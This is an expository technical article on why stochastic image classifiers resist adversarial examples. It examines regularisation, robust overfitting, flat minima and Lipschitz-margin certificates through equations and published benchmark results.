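# Randomness as Regularisation: Why Stochastic Neural Networks Resist Adversarial Examples, and the Link to Lipschitz Constraints

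## Stochastic networks and the claim that their noise is a regulariser

In a stochastic neural network, noise enters somewhere between the input and the output, so the output depends on random draws as well as on the input. The network's scores for the same photograph may differ slightly from one run to the next. In *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues mention several reasons for building such networks: less overfitting, estimates of confidence, smaller models and resistance to adversarial attack.

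An adversarial attack changes an input very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Noisy networks often resist these attacks better than ordinary networks of the same design, which is puzzling. A popular explanation treats the noise as a regulariser. On this view, the noise acts during training and produces a network whose output cannot change very fast as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant is the usual measure of this maximum rate of change.

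*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) derives the structure of its noise from the differences between a network's internal activations on clean and modified images, and reports that this structured noise protects better than unstructured noise across a wide range of attacks. Researchers mostly agree that noisy networks often do well in such tests, but they disagree about why.

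### Adversarial examples and how an attacker finds them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as an x′ that is close to x under some chosen distance but that the network assigns to a class other than the true one.

Anyone who tests a network defines "close" by fixing a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm, which measures the size of that change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to about three per cent of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and it lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the network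 still classifies correctly after a specified attack, and it means very little unless the norm and budget are given.

What the attacker knows also matters. In a black-box attack the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while in a white-box attack the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. For random networks, Athalye and colleagues give the attacker the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw the network will use to classify the finished adversarial example, and much of the dispute concerns that missing information.

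The attacker's problem is to choose a change δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while δ stays within the budget ε. (The loss is the number that training tries to make small; it is high when the network gives the true class y a low score.) The main tool is the input gradient ∇ₓL, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. For a small δ, the loss rises by roughly the inner product of ∇ₓL and δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the way to make that product largest is to push every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign. This gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

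x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The trouble with a single step is that the gradient at x may be a poor guide some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

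The same paper turned the attack into a training method, adversarial training, in which the network learns from PGD-perturbed images instead of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network was 46 per cent accurate under an iterative white-box attack. Adversarial training is the baseline that stochastic networks have to beat, and they are often trained with it too.

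### Where the noise enters, and when

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) write a stochastic classifier as f(x, Θ), where x is the input and Θ is a random vector that represents all the randomness in the model. This definition is deliberately broad, and Θ can enter the model in different places.

Randomness can be added at the input. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined rescales each image to a random size and then pads it with zeros at random. Randomness can also be added to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, usually by adding a Gaussian value to each. Other methods make the weights random. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) adds Gaussian noise to the weights and learns the noise strength for each layer during training, while a Bayesian neural network learns a probability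 distribution over its weights and draws from it. Parts of the network can also be switched off at random. Dropout sets random activations to zero, and stochastic depth skips whole layers. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the link between skipped layers and Lipschitz continuity as "less explored".

When the noise occurs matters at least as much as where. Training noise is present while the network learns its weights, and prediction noise is present when the finished network classifies an input. A network can have training noise without prediction noise. For example, *Faults That Fortify* (2026) trains a network on a graphics processor run below its normal voltage, so that the hardware itself supplies the randomness, and then classifies deterministically.

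Adding noise only at test time works badly. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 reduced a network trained without noise to guessing. Training with noise was necessary to restore its accuracy on clean images. Designers who want noise at prediction time therefore have to add it during training too, so when such a network is more robust than an ordinary one, it is hard to tell which of the two changes is responsible.

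### Averaged predictions and the attacks that match them

A network that gives a different answer on each draw needs some rule for settling on one. The common rule is the averaged prediction: take the mean output over the random draws, E[f(x, Θ)], and choose the class with the highest mean. Nobody can compute that mean exactly for a realistic network, so in practice the classifier averages over S draws:

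f̄(x) = (1/S) · [f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θ_S)]

Randomised smoothing relies on a similar average, or a majority vote, over noisy copies of the input to obtain a provable guarantee.

When an attacker runs ordinary PGD against such a network, each gradient comes from one random draw, which the network will almost surely never use again. That gradient is the average gradient over all draws plus an error specific to this draw, and PGD follows both. If the error is large, PGD uses most of its perturbation budget to move the image in directions that don't help the attack. The network then looks robust even though adversarial examples may be close by. This is called gradient masking, where the attack fails because the gradients are uninformative.

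The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which had a different purpose, namely images that go on fooling a classifier when the angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker aims at the expected loss instead of the loss on one draw. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, sampling is enough to estimate it:

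∇ₓE[L(f(x, Θ), y)] ≈ (1/k) · [∇ₓL(f(x, θ₁), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f(x, θₖ), y)]

At every PGD step, the attacker draws k fresh samples of the noise, averages the k gradients and moves along that average. If the draws are independent, the variance of the error in the averaged gradient falls in proportion to 1/k. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) attacks random weights with a version that needs less computation, drawing one new set of weights per step so that the averaging happens across steps.

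(There is a subtlety in what exactly the attacker averages. The defender classifies from the mean output, so the attacker might prefer the gradient of the loss of that mean to the mean of the separate loss gradients. Däubener and Fischer point out that the two agree when the loss is linear in the outputs, as it is for the difference between two fixed class scores, but not for the usual cross-entropy loss.)

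Two defences that Athalye and colleagues broke with EOT show how much it matters. Stochastic activation pruning zeroes activations at random with unequal probabilities, and its designers had tested it only against a single gradient step. With k = 10, and after repairing a numerical fault in the gradient computation, Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. EOT also reduced the accuracy of the random resizing defence to zero, from 32.8 per cent under its designers' strongest attack.

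So a robustness figure for a noisy network is weak evidence until someone has attacked the network using averaged gradients. But Däubener and Fischer cite several later stochastic networks that stayed more robust than ordinary ones under stronger attacks, and a theory of noise has to explain this remaining advantage.

### Regularisation, margins and the Lipschitz constant

Regularisation is any change to the training procedure that aims to lower the error on new data rather than on the training set. It aims to reduce overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new data. Often the change is an explicit penalty, so that training minimises the loss plus λ times some quantity such as the squared size of the weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. A method can also regularise without an explicit penalty, and noise is the classic example.

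The margin connects regularisation to attacks. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly, and the attacker tries to push it to zero or below.

The Lipschitz constant limits how quickly that can happen. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, it is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant takes the largest ratio over all inputs, the local constant only over those near one given input. For a linear score w·x the Euclidean constant is the length of w. If w = (3, 4), the constant is 5: moving the input a distance of 0.1 along w raises the score by 0.5, and no other move of that length raises it more.

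The input gradient of a linear score is w everywhere, so its local and global Lipschitz constants are equal. For a curved function, the constant is the largest gradient norm in the region (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*). The constant also depends on the norm used for the perturbation budget. If the budget is in ℓ∞, the gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute entries, so the score with w = (3, 4) has constant 7.

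A small gradient at one point is a much weaker property than a small local Lipschitz constant, because the function may be flat at x and climb steeply nearby. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) warns that gradient size at the data point is therefore known to give a false sense of security, and that a guarantee needs an upper bound on the gradients in the surrounding region.

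### The argument in four premises

Rakin and colleagues argue that training with Gaussian noise regularises a model, "thus improving model robustness against input variation". This inference has unstated steps, and in its Lipschitz form the argument needs four premises.

1. *Training noise adds a penalty to the loss.* This is the oldest part. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, starts from the result that noise on a network's inputs amounts to an extra term in the error function. His concern was generalisation, and the noise was in the input, not in hidden layers or weights.

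2. *The penalty limits the Lipschitz constant.* Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, claim exactly this for noise added throughout a network. The premise asks for more than the first one does, since a penalty could lower sensitivity on average, at the training points, and still leave steep places elsewhere.

3. *A small Lipschitz constant gives robustness.* Authors differ in how firmly they put this. According to *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), networks with smaller constants "are expected to be more robust"; *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) says only that a small constant "may imply" that no adversarial examples exist. The caution is sensible. Suppose the margin is 2 and, as a function of the input, has constant 5. The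 attacker must then move the input at least 2/5 = 0.4 to change the class. Halve the constant alone and the distance doubles, but halve the margin along with it and nothing has improved.

4. *This mechanism, and not something else, produces the robustness observed.* The first three premises could all be true of a network that owes most of its robustness to another cause.

The results of Rakin and colleagues complicate the fourth premise. On CIFAR-10, their 20-layer network with noisy weights and adversarial training kept about 46 per cent accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with budget 8/255, and they report a gain of 6.8 percentage points over adversarial training without noise. That gain could come from the noise in training, the noise at prediction, or the interaction of either with the adversarial examples. When they trained the noisy network on clean images only, its accuracy under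 PGD was zero. But the noise strength was learned, and training had reduced it almost to nothing, so this result does not show that noise is useless by itself.

The Lipschitz account has three main rivals. The first is that noise stops the network from fitting quirks of the training set, and that a network which generalises better may also classify attacked test images better, whatever its Lipschitz constant. The second is that the mean over many draws is a smoother function than any single draw, so the protection arises during prediction rather than training. The third, which Däubener and Fischer develop, is that the attacker computes a perturbation on one set of draws but the network classifies the perturbed image with another, so the perturbation points partly in the wrong direction.

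These accounts can all be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If training noise has made the network less sensitive or less overfitted, the benefit is in the weights, and some of it should remain when the prediction noise is turned off. Averaging and misdirection both require that noise. If the advantage comes from misdirection, it should shrink as the attacker averages over more draws.

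## Less overfitting as the explanation

When noise shifts a network's weights or activations at every training step, fitting a training image helps little unless the fit survives the shift. Patterns shared by a whole class of images usually survive, but quirks of a single image, such as a blemish that happens to accompany a wrong label, are harder to store because they require many weights to be set precisely. On this account, adversarial examples exploit such quirks, so a network that has stored fewer of them is harder to fool.

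*Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that, in networks that draw their weights from learned distributions, the randomness acts as regularisation and so improves both generalisation and robustness. It also offers misdirection as an explanation for the robustness, since an attacker's gradients may not carry over to the next draw of the weights.

Whether the regularisation argument works depends on what "overfitting" means. A network's clean accuracy can be lower on test data than on training data, and so can its adversarial accuracy, but these two gaps behave very differently.

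### Ordinary overfitting and robust overfitting

Ordinary overfitting concerns clean images and is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. It does surprisingly little harm in modern networks. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes the standard practice of training very large networks for as long as possible, which works because test error usually keeps falling along with training error.

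Robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training when adversarial accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) reached 84 per cent adversarial accuracy on the training images but only 43 per cent on the test images. It also reports that the gap between training and test accuracy is always below 10 points in ordinary training on clean images.

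(A third phenomenon has a similar name. In catastrophic overfitting, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes from the other two, a network trained against one-step attacks abruptly loses nearly all its accuracy against multi-step ones. Robust overfitting is gradual and occurs with multi-step training.)

### Good generalisation without robustness

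Noise is unlikely to make a network robust just by narrowing its clean gap, because ordinary networks already have a small clean gap and almost no robustness. When Rakin and colleagues trained a network on clean images, its learned noise nearly vanished. The network's clean gap was less than 10 points, but its accuracy under PGD was zero.

Test accuracy is an average over images from the same source as the training images. An attacker searches for the worst point near each image, and such points barely affect that average. In an extreme case mentioned by Bubeck and Sellke (2021) in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, a function can fit every training point with an exponentially small average squared gradient and still have a large Lipschitz constant, because the constant depends on the single steepest place.

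There is also evidence that clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy can move in opposite directions. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) observed in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that every method then known to improve robustness had lowered accuracy on clean test images. This counts against the view that robustness is a by-product of better clean generalisation.

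*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network gave no significant gain in robustness at any noise strength, and that accuracy under attack fell as the noise grew. This result fits any version of the overfitting account, because noise added after training can't prevent overfitting that has already happened. But it is weak support, because the network had no robustness to begin with.

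### The late decline in adversarial training

The robust version of the account has more going for it, because here there is a large gap for noise to close. Rice and colleagues trained networks adversarially on four image data sets and followed their adversarial accuracy on test images throughout. On CIFAR-10 it peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, and then declined for the rest of training. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results under ℓ∞ attacks were:

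| Data set | Budget | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the drop in adversarial accuracy ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor wider networks eliminated the drop, although wider networks had higher adversarial accuracy overall.

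The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where the model performed best. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, had a published adversarial accuracy of 56.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7 per cent by stopping plain adversarial training early. Any claim that a new method beats adversarial training therefore needs a baseline that was not trained past its best point.

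They also tried the standard remedies for ordinary overfitting on an 18-layer network. With penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights, cutout (which masks a random patch of each training image) or mixup (which trains on blends of two images), adversarial accuracy ended between 44.8 and 51.2 per cent. Early stopping alone gave 53.1 per cent. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 59.8 per cent.

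None of these methods adds noise to weights or activations, but Cutout adds noise to the input during training. It performed best of the four at the end of training, yet still did worse than early stopping, so randomness during training does not necessarily prevent robust overfitting.

### Flat minima and noisy weights

Adversarial training overfits badly, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two factors that empirical studies have pointed to as reasons. One is that the network memorises examples it cannot classify robustly. The other is a sharp loss landscape, in which a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

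The sharpness explanation is the one that connects with random weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measured sharpness by moving a network's weights along a random Gaussian direction, scaled to the size of each filter, and attacking the altered network afresh at every point. The loss landscape was flat until adversarial test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, and became sharper as the robust generalisation gap opened. Flatter landscapes also went with smaller gaps across different training methods.

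Noise in the weights plausibly favours flat places. Let ρ(w) be the average loss on attacked training images at weights w, and add Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ to each weight. Where ρ is smooth, a second-order expansion gives

E[ρ(w + u)] ≈ ρ(w) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

Here H is the Hessian of ρ with respect to the weights, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along the weight coordinates. The first-order term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Training on noisy weights thus adds a penalty on curvature with respect to the weights. This penalty need not limit the Lipschitz constant, which measures steepness with respect to the input.

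A flat landscape and a small gap also aren't enough for high adversarial accuracy on test images if training accuracy is low. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap in these experiments, but not the highest adversarial accuracy on test images, because it halted training when accuracy on attacked training images was only about 60 per cent.

The remedy proposed in that work perturbs the weights in the worst direction instead of a random one, so it is not a test of random noise. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reduces overfitting without adding noise, by using activation functions that bend less sharply.

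Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct test of random weights in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*. They start from TRADES and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to the weights in the adversarial part of the loss. They replace the average over this noise with the first terms of a Taylor expansion, which contain the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. They report higher clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with several architectures.

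This result is useful because the algorithm returns an ordinary network with fixed weights. Its predictions have no noise to average over or to misdirect an attacker, so any gain must come from what the network learned.

Jin and colleagues' results are less informative about robust overfitting. They report the highest adversarial accuracy that any checkpoint reached, which shows a higher peak but not whether noise prevents the decline after it. Their derivation also has a gap. They use Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages, to bound the loss of a sum by the sum of the losses. This step can fail for a convex function such as the square, since (1 + 1)² is 4 while 1² + 1² is 2. The method may well work, but the objective it minimises is not a proven bound on the noisy loss.

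### Adv-BNN: a Bayesian network trained on attacked images

Adv-BNN, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps its noise at prediction time. Each weight has a learned mean μ and a learned standard deviation σ, and the network draws a fresh value μ + σ·ε, with ε standard Gaussian, every time it runs. Training minimises

−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢᵃᵈᵛ, w) + (α/N) · KL(q ‖ p)

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss over N training images, computed on attacked images xᵢᵃᵈᵛ with randomly drawn weights w. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learned weight distribution q differs from a fixed prior p, a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s₀. The factor α, between 0 and 1, weakens the KL term when the data set is small or the network is large.

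For a single weight the KL term has a closed form:

KL = log(s₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½

This formula contains two regularisers. The part with μ² is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the mean weights. The parts with σ are smallest at σ = s₀ and grow without limit as σ goes to zero, so they prevent training from reducing the noise to zero. Rakin and colleagues had no such term, and their learned noise shrank almost to nothing.

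At each training step the algorithm runs PGD against the random network, drawing new weights as it goes. It then holds the attacked images fixed, draws the weights once more and updates their means and standard deviations. To classify an image, it averages the predicted probabilities over several draws. Ten to twenty draws were enough on the one data set where Liu and colleagues checked.

The experiments compared Adv-BNN with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (5,000 training images of 96 × 96 pixels) and ImageNet-143 (a subset of ImageNet with 18,073 training images of 64 × 64 pixels). The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly under ℓ∞ PGD attacks with increasing perturbation limits.

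| Data set | Method | No attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 68.7 | 45.4 | 26.9 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 |

| Data set | Method | No attack | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
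|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7 | 37.6 | 23.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-143 | Adv-BNN | 47.3 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |

On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN's robustness gain is 14.3 points at a budget of 0.035, slightly more than 8/255. Clean accuracy fell a little on all three data sets, so the robustness gain does not come from classifying clean images better.

The most telling result is that a Bayesian network trained on clean images, without adversarial training, had "no defense functionality", as Liu and colleagues put it. They also measured how well adversarial examples transfer between networks, as the share of a direct attack's damage that remains when the attacker uses another network's gradients. Between the Bayesian network and an undefended one, the share was about 85 per cent in both directions, so the random weights had barely changed where the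 network was vulnerable.

This is roughly the pattern to expect if noise helps adversarial accuracy carry over from training to test images. A network trained on clean images has no adversarial accuracy even on its training images, so it has none to carry over.

### Liu and colleagues' Lipschitz reading

Liu and colleagues explain their result in terms of the local Lipschitz constant, and their explanation joins the overfitting account to the Lipschitz one. For a small budget γ, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about γ times the norm of the input gradient, so adversarial training approximately minimises

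L(x, y) + γ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖

Adversarial training therefore reduces the input gradient directly, but only at the training images. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the local Lipschitz value on CIFAR-10 stays very large at test images.

On this reading, robust overfitting is a failure of local smoothness to generalise, and random weights help it generalise. "Less overfitting" and "smaller Lipschitz constant" would then be partly the same explanation. The experiment does not establish this, because Liu and colleagues did not measure local Lipschitz values at training or test images, or report adversarial accuracy on the training set. Without those numbers, we cannot tell whether the gap between training and test data narrowed, since adversarial accuracy could have risen on both.

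The comparison also does not isolate training noise. Adv-BNN differs from its baseline in having noise during training, noise and averaging at prediction, and a KL term that includes weight decay. No run removes just one of these. Liu and colleagues take the significant improvement over both parent methods as a sign that randomness and adversarial training contribute independently, but the Bayesian network has no effect alone and a large effect in combination, which looks more like an interaction.

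The baseline may also have overfitted. The comparison dates from 2018, two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. If Liu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network after its robustness had peaked, part of the 14.3-point gain reflects the baseline's decline. Rice and colleagues measured a fall of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture, and a similar fall here would account for more than half of the gain.

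### Fitting noisy labels forces a large Lipschitz constant

There is a theorem that connects overfitting with the Lipschitz constant directly, which Bubeck and Sellke call the law of robustness. It concerns n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function can achieve an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a function whose training error is σ² − ε has fitted some of the randomness in its training labels. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such function f from a smoothly parametrised family with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

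Lip(f) ≳ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and as many parameters as examples, the square root is 10. To bring it down to 1 takes 100 times as many parameters. A network that fits noise smoothly has to be very large.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. Suppose a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is to match random labels of ±1. It must be high at some data points and low at others, but isoperimetry makes one of these events rare, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The probability of matching all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so the probability that any of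 them matches all the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least of the order of √(nd/p).

The theorem suggests that training noise could help by keeping the network's training error from falling below the level of noise in the labels, since the bound would then not apply. Finlay and colleagues illustrate the reverse direction, in which limiting the Lipschitz constant reduces overfitting, with a toy problem where 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A function trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant ignores the wrong labels and recovers the right ones.

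Escaping a lower bound is a modest achievement, however. It removes one reason for the Lipschitz constant to be large without making it small. And regularisation could even work the other way. If noise reduced the effective number of parameters while the network still fitted the noisy labels, then putting the smaller number into the formula would raise the bound. (Bubeck and Sellke note that regularisation may reduce effective complexity, but their proof counts actual parameters and they see no easy way to change this.)

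The bound is also poor at predicting actual values. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives it with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, under the condition that nε² ≥ 4096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05, ε must be at least 0.69. But ε cannot exceed σ², which is at most 1, so the guarantee covers only data whose labels are mostly noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound for arbitrary bounded data grows only as n to the power 1/d, which is about 1.3 for 50,000 examples in 40 dimensions.

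Bubeck and Sellke think the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments confirms that stopping at the noise level avoids the problem. That seems too generous, because Rice and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy on test images, while the law relates clean training error to the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke themselves call the interplay of these quantities "a fantastic open problem".

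More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up that problem, with theory and no experiments. Their central inequality is short enough to derive here. Let R be the clean training error of a function with Lipschitz constant L, in squared loss, and let the attacker move each input by at most ρ. An attack changes the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The expected error under attack on new data is at least σ², because even the clean error is. Hence

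robust gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. So a smooth enough function that fits noisy labels must have a gap between training and test error under attack. More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L. Over all bounded Lipschitz functions, the bound is still of order n^(1/d), but for functions with small loss under attack it also depends on ρ.

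The inequality is correct, but it explains less about robust overfitting than it seems to. The guaranteed gap is largest when Lρ is zero, where it is the ordinary gap on clean data (0.21 in the example). The argument therefore covers only ordinary overfitting that carries over to attacked inputs. But *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* points out that longer adversarial training improves accuracy on clean test images while adversarial accuracy declines.

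## What a Lipschitz bound says about robustness

Robustness depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant, so the third premise of the Lipschitz argument, that a small Lipschitz constant gives robustness, is false as stated. The correct version, which includes the margin, can be proved in a few lines.

### The margin divided by the constant

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, and let class c have the highest score at x, with margin M. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector Δ, whose length is at most L · ‖δ‖₂. To change the class, the attacker must bring the lead of c over some other class j down to zero. That lead changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, and

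|Δ_c − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

The √2 covers the attacker's best case, in which the score of c falls by t while the score of j rises by t. The lead then shrinks by 2t, although Δ has length only √2 · t. Every lead is at least M to begin with, so no perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can change the class. With L = 1 and M = 0.5, this distance is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this bound, and nobody can improve it without knowing more about the network than L and M. Take a classifier whose two scores are simply the two coordinates of its input, so that L = 1. At the point (0.5, 0) the margin is 0.5. The nearest point where the scores tie is (0.25, 0.25), which is exactly 0.354 away. (If L is the constant of the margin itself rather than of the score vector, the √2 drops out.)

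Such a guaranteed distance is called a certificate. It guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidently wrong network with a large certificate stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least some radius ε. The true share of inputs that withstand every attack of size ε is at least this high. Adversarial accuracy can overestimate that share, because a stronger attack might succeed where the chosen one failed.

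### Why the constant means nothing by itself

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 doesn't change how it classifies any input, so the attacker's task stays the same. The Lipschitz constant L and the margin M both become ten times larger, so the certificate doesn't change either. Similarly, dividing the scores by L gives any network with a finite Lipschitz constant a new constant of exactly 1 without making it more robust.

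In the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero. No attack can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier.

Certifying a radius r requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by at least √2 · r · L. Tsuzuku and colleagues built a training method, Lipschitz-margin training, around this condition. Before computing the loss, it adds √2 · r · L to every score except that of the correct class, so the loss is low only if the correct class still has the highest score. Rescaling the scores can't make a failing example meet the condition, because it multiplies the correct class's lead and √2 · r · L by the same factor.

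They tested the method on SVHN, the house-number data set, with a 16-layer network. They compared it with weight decay, a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer, and Parseval networks, which keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal. The attack was Carlini–Wagner, which uses direct optimisation to search for a small successful perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent at several Euclidean perturbation sizes.

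| Perturbation size | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 17.9 | 20.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 17.7 |

The two methods that constrain the layers regardless of the margin did no better overall than weight decay. Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points but raised accuracy against perturbations of size 0.5 from 21 to 55 per cent. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their method did better because it enlarges the margins and accounts for the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and had cancelled the other methods' constraints on the weights.

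The attack was fairly weak by later standards (100 steps from a single starting point), so the absolute figures may overstate the robustness of all four networks. But none of the networks is random, so the gain can't come from averaging or from attacks computed on a different random draw from the one being tested. Controlling the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant seems to improve robustness without noise.

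### Robust classifiers with a large constant

The certificate is a sufficient condition for robustness, but a classifier can be much more robust than it guarantees. Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), where f is 100x cut off at −1 and 1. At x = 1, an attacker must move the input a distance of 1 to change the class. But the score's steep slope near zero makes the global Lipschitz constant 100, and the score at x = 1 is 1, so the certificate guarantees robustness only up to a distance of 1/100.

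Hein and Andriushchenko saw this difficulty in 2017. The ideal robust classifier, they argue, is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and the sharp transitions determine its global constant. Their certificate uses only the steepness near the input in question. For a rival class j, let G_j(R) be the largest gradient norm of the difference f_c − f_j within a distance R of x. Then the class cannot change within the distance

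max over R of min{ R, min over j of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R) }

The proof considers an attacker moving in a straight line from x. The lead over class j shrinks by at most G_j(R) per unit of distance, so it lasts for a distance of at least [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R). The gradient bound applies only within distance R of x, so the guaranteed distance cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this cap but may include steeper regions, which would increase G_j(R). The formula therefore uses the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance.

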